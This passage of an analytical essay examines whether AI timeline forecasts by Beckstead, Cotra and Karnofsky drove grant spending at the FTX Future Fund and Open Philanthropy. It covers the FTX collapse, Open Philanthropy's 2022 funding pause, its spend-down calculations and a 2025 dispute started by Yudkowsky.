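Beckstead and Cotra were forecasting slightly different events. Beckstead asked readers to imagine AI systems that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. He would count AGI as having arrived once AI caused an equally profound change, even if it could not do every job. AI that automated science and technology would probably be enough. Cotra's test was economic growth ten times faster than today's, and by 2022 she thought AI that automated AI research would soon lead to it.

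The event Cotra was forecasting could therefore come somewhat earlier than Beckstead's. A ten-year difference would explain most of the gap between their dates at 20% probability, but only a fifth of the 50-year gap at 60%. Beckstead's timeline really was longer than Cotra's, and longer even than her own earlier one.

The head of the largest new fund considered her revision, the best-known shorter forecast of the year, but kept his own. He cited her 2020 report in support of his very wide estimate of the compute AGI would need, and added that her updated timelines were shorter. Linear interpolation of her new forecast gives a probability of about 53% by the start of 2043. If he had adopted it and treated the event she forecast as equivalent to his, he would have passed the 45% threshold without any prize entry.

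GPT-3 and its successors play only a small part in his reasons. He had long believed that computers would eventually do what brains do, and his starting estimate, before any detailed evidence about AI, had long given AGI a reasonable chance within 20 years. Progress in deep learning impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five or ten years, but no argument for such short timelines had moved him far from his earlier models.

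He treated AI as a top priority even though his median date for AGI was in the 2080s. His distribution gives AGI about a 41% chance of arriving by 2070. Multiplying that by his 15% estimate for loss of control gives about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by then and ends in catastrophe. Those odds could justify a large budget for a fund focused on the distant future, much as Karnofsky had justified one in 2016 by a 10% chance of early arrival.

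### Whether a changed forecast would have moved the money

Beckstead wrote that if the fund's view of AI was wrong, finding out would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". The prize thresholds were a move from 20% to 45%, which multiplies the odds by 3.3, or from 20% to 10%, which divides them by 2.25. Cotra's revision had roughly tripled her odds of arrival by 2036. Beckstead evidently thought a change of about that size could matter a great deal to a budget.

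This is the clearest statement by any funder of the period that its spending depended on a timeline. But he was describing money the fund might give in future. The fund had already awarded $20 million for AI by June, and he referred to "tens of millions" already spent in the area. He did not say how much more the fund would give to AI at a probability of 45%, or how much less at 10%. A higher probability might have led it to spend faster or choose different projects without raising the total.

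Some of Beckstead's readers thought the prize covered too few of the beliefs behind the budget. One pointed out that a tenfold change in the expected cost of making AI safe would affect the value of a grant as much as a tenfold change in the risk, and might be easier to argue for. The same reader noticed that nobody could win by showing that the fund was right about the risk but funding the wrong kind of work. Others said Beckstead's probabilities were too low. One cited Kokotajlo's work on compute to argue for at least 50% by 2043, close to the figure that Cotra's revision implies.

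Beckstead had tried to guard against his own bias by arranging for independent superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, to review some of the entries and award their own prizes. Entrants might otherwise have doubted that people who had spent so much on AI risk would admit a mistake. FTX collapsed six weeks before the contest was due to close on 23 December, so nobody found out whether a better argument would have changed the fund's grants.

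### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. As it failed, the Future Fund's team resigned, citing "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind their money. According to Fortune (2022), they believed the fund could not honour most of its current grants. Beckstead added a note to the contest announcement saying it was now very unlikely to pay any prizes. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud over the loss of customers' deposits, so some of the money that had appeared to be his was theirs.

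Published totals for FTX's giving differ widely because they count different things. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits claimed to have donated $190 million to all causes. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* page puts the fund's own grants at around $100 million. The fund had announced a larger total of $132 million by June, but that figure included investments. None of these totals separates money that recipients had received from money they were still waiting for.

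*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* relayed the largest figure, from a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations working on AI. This total can mislead because FTX had paid about $500 million for its shares in Anthropic, which leaves only about $30 million for all the other organisations. That remainder is plausible, given that the Future Fund had awarded $20 million for AI by June.

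Even recipients who had been paid might have to return the money. A bankrupt company's managers can try to recover payments it made before it failed, to repay its creditors. In late 2023, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's new managers were looking into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety. That December, Effective Ventures, a group of charities that included 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

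The managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than twice the $500 million FTX had paid. The proceeds went towards repaying creditors, and Anthropic kept the $500 million.

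## Whether shorter timelines governed the money

In 2020 and 2021, Open Philanthropy's donors were getting richer while forecasters were shortening their AI timelines, so either could explain the rise in its AI grants. Its grants to other causes help to separate the two explanations, because shorter timelines would not explain increased spending on mosquito nets. The period after August 2022 also helps, because timelines were still shortening while the donors' assets were falling.

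### Causes that have nothing to do with AI

GiveWell recommends charities that save or improve lives at low cost, mostly in poor countries. Karnofsky and Berger reported that Open Philanthropy's support for those recommendations rose from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021. The $300 million was a commitment. Open Philanthropy had already given some of it, including $27 million for malaria nets in two Nigerian states, and GiveWell was to direct the rest.

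| Cause | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommendations | $100 million (2020) | $300 million (2021) | 3 times |
| AI safety | at most $26 million (yearly average, 2015–2020) | $64 million (2021) | about 2.5 times or more |
| AI safety | $64 million (2021) | $72 million (2022) | 1.1 times |
| All catastrophic risks | 2019 | 2022 | over 7 times |
| All causes | $298 million (2019) | over $750 million (2023) | over 2.5 times |

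Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell grew by $200 million in a single year, which was more than its AI grants had grown over several years and about three times everything it awarded for AI safety in 2021. It also gave $50 million to turn its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation, and set aside $150 million for a "Regranting Challenge" to support grantmakers at other foundations. Open Philanthropy could therefore expand very quickly without any change in its view of AI.

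That doesn't mean wealth set the AI budget. Open Philanthropy could give another $200 million to the charities GiveWell recommended with little extra work, because GiveWell's researchers had already assessed them. For AI grants, Open Philanthropy's own few specialists had to find and assess the recipients. A funder with a small staff might therefore send most of any new money to GiveWell's charities even if it considered AI more urgent. AI grants might also have grown less if forecasts had not changed.

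However, Berger wrote in Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 that its grants for catastrophic risks had risen more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, far faster than its giving as a whole. This portfolio, which Open Philanthropy called "longtermist" until 2023, covers AI, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community. If wealth had been the only cause, the portfolios should have grown at more similar rates. Shorter timelines may have favoured this one, but so may the Covid-19 pandemic and the growing number of people looking for this kind of work. The growth is also measured from 2019, so some of it may have come before GPT-3's release in 2020.

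Berger's sevenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the grants database. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology alone received $55 million in 2019, and seven times that is $385 million. AI safety and longtermist community growth together received about $144 million in 2022, so pandemic grants would have had to total around $240 million to make up the difference, which seems far too much. Berger was probably counting differently, perhaps by spreading large grants over several years, so his figure can't be compared directly with the AI totals.

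Support for GiveWell fell as quickly as it had risen. In 2023 Open Philanthropy announced that it would cut this support to $100 million a year, its 2020 level. GiveWell attributed the cut to Open Philanthropy's lower assets and its shift in strategy toward other opportunities, and said the funder's opinion of GiveWell's recommendations had not changed.

Berger explained why wealth should affect health grants more than grants for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy sets a bar for its grants, the minimum good each dollar must do. Most health projects it considers are close to the bar, while projects on catastrophic risks range from far above it to far below.

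Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten health projects do 96, 97, 98 and so on up to 105 units of good per dollar, and ten AI projects do 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190. With the bar at 95, the funder supports all ten health projects and five of the AI projects. If its assets fall and it raises the bar to 105, it supports only one health project but the same five AI projects.

So even if only the donors' wealth had changed, health grants should have swung more widely than AI grants. The sharp rise and fall in GiveWell's money is good evidence that wealth mattered, but the steadier AI totals don't show that donors protected AI grants because of a forecast.

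### The pause of November 2022

Much of Moskovitz's wealth was in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by roughly half during 2022. By March 2024 they had recovered to about a quarter below their level at the end of 2021.

In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth. He repeated the reasons in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023). Open Philanthropy had to choose among more projects, Meta's share price had fallen, and both the community and Open Philanthropy's rate of spending were still growing. None of these reasons concerned when advanced AI might arrive.

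Three months after Cotra published her shorter forecast, Open Philanthropy stopped making most new commitments in the field the forecast concerned. If forecasts had governed its spending, it should have been looking for ways to spend sooner. During the pause, staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar, especially small ones. The pause ended around the turn of the year, so it covered most of the first month after ChatGPT's release.

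To set the new bar, each team's leader ranked nearly all the grants the team had made in the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list, which also included some grants from funders connected with FTX. He divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of each possible cut-off. Staff would fund anything as good as the first four tiers, and would fund projects in the fifth tier under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to assess.

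About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months, by value, would have met the stricter standard, and about 70% would have met the looser one. Karnofsky's best estimate was 55%. He still expected total longtermist funding to stay level or rise, because FTX's collapse had left so many good projects without money. He didn't publish the ranking, although several grantees said they would be happy to have their own tiers made public. If staff had come to think AI was closer, one would expect AI grants to have ranked higher than the others, but outsiders can't check this without the ranking.

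### How fast to spend

Karnofsky also explained how he chose a total. He asked how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital over the next 20 to 50 years. This is the same calculation as for a mortgage or an annuity. If investments earn a return r after inflation, a funder that wants its money to last n years can spend this share of its starting capital each year:

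r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Karnofsky assumed a 5% return and gave the results for 20 and 50 years. The table's other rows apply the same formula to the three short cases he later said he had planned for.

| Years until the money runs out | Share of starting capital spent each year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 3 | 37% |

He remarked that it made no huge difference whether the money lasted 20 years or 50, though the difference between five years and 20 is large.

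He wrote that longtermist spending under the new policy could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital in 20 years. That implies Open Philanthropy was spending around 4% of the capital a year under the policy. Investments earning 5% would more than replace that, so the money would never run out. Even at the 20-year pace, the money would last until 2043, and Cotra's revised forecast put the chance of transformative AI before then at slightly above 50%.

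This is the strongest documentary evidence that short timelines did not determine the overall amount. Karnofsky described the exercise as messy and quick, and he intended spending to rise because he expected good opportunities to grow faster than capital for a few years. A funder may also have good reason to hold money back if there is little worth funding today. But a funder that had based its budget on AI arriving within ten years would have started with a much higher figure.

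### After ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety fell from $72 million in 2022 to about $46 million in 2023. Berger wrote that its grants for catastrophic risks as a whole had not increased much in 2023, and that it had expanded its staff more than its spending. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for testing AI agents built on language models and for studying the effects of such models, and it started a large round of hiring. Berger thought it should have hired sooner. Grants for catastrophic risks had grown sevenfold, while the staff who worked on them had only doubled.

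At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began an internal review of how to divide its money between catastrophic risks and global health. It concluded that it should roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find projects above its new, higher funding bar.

Two of Berger's three reasons were the effect of falling assets on health grants and the loss of FTX. Open Philanthropy had expected, "very wrongly, in hindsight" in Berger's words, that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to the same causes. FTX's collapse cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the good done by one more dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. If the expected total falls from $30 billion to $14 billion, the next dollar does 30/14, or about 2.1, times as much good.

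FTX's collapse both raised Open Philanthropy's bar for grants and strengthened the case for spending more. FTX's former grantees needed support, so Open Philanthropy could fund better projects than before but had to turn more of them down. Open Philanthropy had earlier helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. Berger wrote that this apparent abundance had lowered Open Philanthropy's bar and that the purchase would not have met the new one.

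Berger's third reason was that AI had become prominent and governments were now willing to act, though few other philanthropists had started to give. He added that some of his colleagues had already expected breakthroughs like those of the past two years, but he had not, and the continued advances had raised his estimate of how much AI would change the world. Berger was by then in sole charge, because Karnofsky had left the job of co-chief executive in 2023 to work on AI full time.

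So expectations about AI were helping to direct money by March 2024. But Berger was explaining a plan that had not yet produced much new spending, and he listed AI progress alongside two reasons based on changes in wealth. He also discussed how much AI would matter without giving a date for its arrival.

Berger pointed out that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants, while Moskovitz and Tuna control their own money and had recently become more involved. The published timelines all came from Open Philanthropy's staff, not from the donors. The donors' plan to give away their fortune also limited spending. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that their foundation, Good Ventures, was approaching the level of spending that fitted this plan.

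### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky reopened the question in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford, had expected AI too late and underestimated the chance that it would destroy humanity. He also believed that these views had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of better ones. His examples were Cotra's 2020 report, whose median forecast was 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the views these reports represented.

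He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, someone with a shorter median timeline or a higher estimate of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count tolerance of dissent in discussion or a public statement that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such a statement to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship telling everyone there is a 10% chance of it going down within a week, while someone else is trying to get them into the lifeboats.

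Yudkowsky has a stake in the answer because he co-founded MIRI, which wanted Open Philanthropy's money, and he had attacked Cotra's method in 2021. But he invited the people he was accusing to correct him, and several did.

### Did Open Philanthropy expect AI in 30 years?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky on this point. He wrote that if he had to assign Open Philanthropy a single view around 2020, it would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, though this left out a great deal. He said he had known some of its unpublished thinking. He had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI while Open Philanthropy was funding it.

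Documents from the time support them. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050, and Karnofsky's in 2021 was about 2060. This also supports Yudkowsky's memory that leaders who disagreed with Cotra tended to expect AI later. Karnofsky replied that his 2021 posts were the best account of what he had believed for several years. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50%, and he said his old timeline might count as a bad one, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth.

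Karnofsky wrote in the thread that a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action, which makes his earlier position sound bolder than it was. In 2021 his own estimate was "at least 10%", and 40–50% was the highest figure he could sympathise with. The range describes the opinions he found reasonable, and his own could have been near the bottom of it.

Other staff probably expected AI sooner. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research, recalled that many had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk above 10%. In a 2022 post, Cotra likewise wrote that most of her friends and colleagues expected transformative AI soon and that she constantly heard her own timeline was too long. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, also remembered that people around Open Philanthropy had shorter timelines than the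 one in Cotra's report.

Some advisers may have deliberately kept quiet about short timelines. An anonymous commenter described a confidential 2018 talk by two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. According to the commenter, they took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so publicly would attract people to AI without persuading them of the danger. This account can't be checked, but if it is right, published forecasts understate how early some advisers expected AI.

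Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford has the least support. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher there, asked eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability distributions for AGI. He listed their medians in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, only 17 years ahead. Ord took the figures from the original drawings, not from memory. They leave out Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute, and its staff did not control Open Philanthropy's budget. But they show that researchers close to the funders had short timelines three years before GPT-3.

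### Did the 30-year median decide the grants?

Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky had confused the probability people gave to a hypothesis with its influence on what they did. Staff concentrated on scenarios where AI came early and was hard to control because they thought they could do more good there, whatever their median forecasts for its arrival. He thought most of the AI safety money had been aimed at cases with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's thresholds. He argued that the programme would have looked completely different if staff had done what was best assuming AI was over 30 years away.

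He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of AI within 20 years was important to how highly he ranked the cause. Cotra gave further support in a 2021 interview, long before this dispute, when she said that ruling out transformative AI within 30 years would have changed Open Philanthropy's priorities.

Shlegeris's claim about "most" of the money is harder to test. He admitted he wasn't sure how to define it, and the grants database doesn't record which timeline each grant was meant for. Some programmes, such as graduate fellowships, suit a long timeline better because they produce results only after years of training. Redwood also received two of Open Philanthropy's largest AI safety grants, so Shlegeris has reason to think well of the funder's choices.

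Shah doubted, for the same reason, that a median timeline shorter than 30 years would have changed grants for technical research much. He excluded from this claim efforts to persuade the public that AI was close or dangerous. He knew nothing about whether Open Philanthropy was willing to fund those, and remembered few such projects being ready for funding in 2020.

Cotra's prediction in August 2022 agrees with Shah's account. She had just shortened her median timeline by ten years but did not expect the budget to change in practice. The Future Fund also fits this account. Beckstead was prepared to give away up to $1 billion in a year, although his figures imply a median in the 2080s, the latest of any major funder's.

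Yudkowsky's charge and the opposite account, that GPT-3 shortened timelines and so released money, both assume that timeline forecasts controlled the budget. If a long median forecast had been holding money back, AI grants should have risen once medians fell, but in 2023 they declined. Falling assets and a staff shortage could have hidden some effect of shorter timelines, but that effect can't have been strong enough to outweigh them.

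### Planning for three, five and ten years

Karnofsky said that his planning for ten, five and three years included checking that Open Philanthropy was doing the most important things in each case. None of the documents he cited contains such a plan. His 2016 post covers a 20-year period, and his January 2023 spending guidelines are based on the money lasting at least that long.

These are not necessarily inconsistent. He compared himself to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk but doesn't need an exact forecast of its price. By this reasoning, he could choose some grants with a three-year case in mind and still spread the total spending over decades. He also described people with short timelines who had wanted Open Philanthropy to give away as much money as it could. He didn't regret resisting them, even if AI turned out to be a year away.

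He also recalled that people with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted more alignment research and less policy work. Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant before 2020 was for a policy centre, so he acted on his own view rather than theirs. He remembered asking whether this was the right choice for a world with five years left, but his recollection doesn't show whether it was.

Karnofsky is defending his own decisions, and he has ties to companies whose value depends on how people see AI. He had joined Anthropic by July 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He has also disclosed that his wife, Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI.

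There is better evidence that staff took short timelines seriously before ChatGPT. Tom Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gave a median about ten years earlier than Cotra's. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who had done much of the engineering for the report wrote that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features and answering reviewers, and had an almost final version well before ChatGPT. Shah added that a large, cautious organisation could hardly have noticed that short timelines had become respectable, altered its strategy and polished a long report in two months.

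A shorter forecast existed inside Open Philanthropy eight months before Cotra's revision. It doesn't meet Yudkowsky's standard, because Davidson had no grants budget and Open Philanthropy had not yet endorsed the result.

The thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also shows how easily people misdate events by a few months. A commenter quoted Karnofsky as writing in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Readers first set the quote aside because it came after ChatGPT, but Karnofsky had been quoting himself from August. Grant records can also mislead people. Another commenter searched the database for Steinhardt's forecasting contest, found nothing, and concluded that Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for it. Steinhardt replied that it had, probably by paying the forecasting company directly.

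### Yudkowsky's replies

None of this persuaded Yudkowsky. He told Shlegeris that whether the well-dressed passenger deserved credit depended on what would have happened without him. Open Philanthropy supposed that without it, even fewer people would have listened to MIRI, but Yudkowsky was not convinced and thought only ChatGPT had changed people's minds. He accepted that staff had been earnest, but said they had not recognised how hard it is to form beliefs that don't suit one's funders and friends.

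He also thought the money had distorted the research. In his view, a funder that says AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but pays for papers just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good. A commenter called this a poor model of the staff's attitudes. Yudkowsky expected that some researchers would be selected because they agreed with the funder, and that others would know what it wanted to hear. He had no estimate of how much each effect contributed.

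Shah had seen Open Philanthropy try to prevent this. While he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he asked an Open Philanthropy staff member what they believed about some question, and the person refused to answer in case grantees adapted their views to match. Shah found this frustrating. At least one grantmaker was therefore aware of the danger, but any applicant could have read Cotra's public report.

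Yudkowsky's complaint may be more justified in MIRI's own case. A commenter recalled Open Philanthropy writing that it had considered granting MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and had chosen the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. If the commenter is right, Open Philanthropy reduced the grant out of concern for its reputation, a separate consideration from when its staff expected AI.

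Yudkowsky argued that researchers told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear, and cited a group of superforecasters it had hired who, he said, gave AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter traced this to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%. They were also far more sceptical than Open Philanthropy, whose views Yudkowsky suggested they were echoing. Open Philanthropy's Cotra had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

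The order of payments is a problem for Yudkowsky too. Schukraft (2023) stated in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the tournament's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, in December 2022. The forecasters might still have hoped for money later, but nobody had hired them to reassure Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky conceded part of the point and said he should give more weight to the possibility that superforecasters were simply bad at predicting AI.

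### The contest of 2023

Yudkowsky also cited Open Philanthropy's March 2023 call for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He said Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, even though events were moving in the opposite direction. He thought it wanted to look open to challenge, but only from people who considered it too alarmed.

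Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000. It gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

| Main claim or subject of the winning essay | Prize |
|---|---|
| Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years | $50,000 |
| Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its safeguards | $50,000 |
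| AI is very unlikely to deceive its developers about its goals by default | $37,500 |
| How likely AI catastrophe is, judging by comparable cases | $37,500 |
| AI trained to imitate people is probably safe | $25,000 |
| Allowing for uncertainty changes the estimated risk from AI | $25,000 |

Yudkowsky is largely right about the direction. None of the winners is an obvious argument for an earlier date, and most are reasons to worry less. But only one is mainly about timelines, so the contest is better evidence of how Open Philanthropy regarded the risk than of when it expected AI.

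The judges might have favoured comfortable conclusions, as Yudkowsky believed. They might also have received few good essays on the other side, or found little in them that staff hadn't already heard from colleagues with short timelines. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument they disagreed with. A commenter in the 2025 thread believed that Open Philanthropy ran the contest only because FTX had started one and then collapsed, and that it wasn't excited by the entries. Without the losing essays, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

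The contest is weak evidence about what determined the grants. It opened after the period Yudkowsky was complaining about, and its prizes totaled less than 1% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year. Six months after announcing the winners, Open Philanthropy published its plan to double spending on catastrophic risks, which it would not have done if most of those essays had persuaded it.
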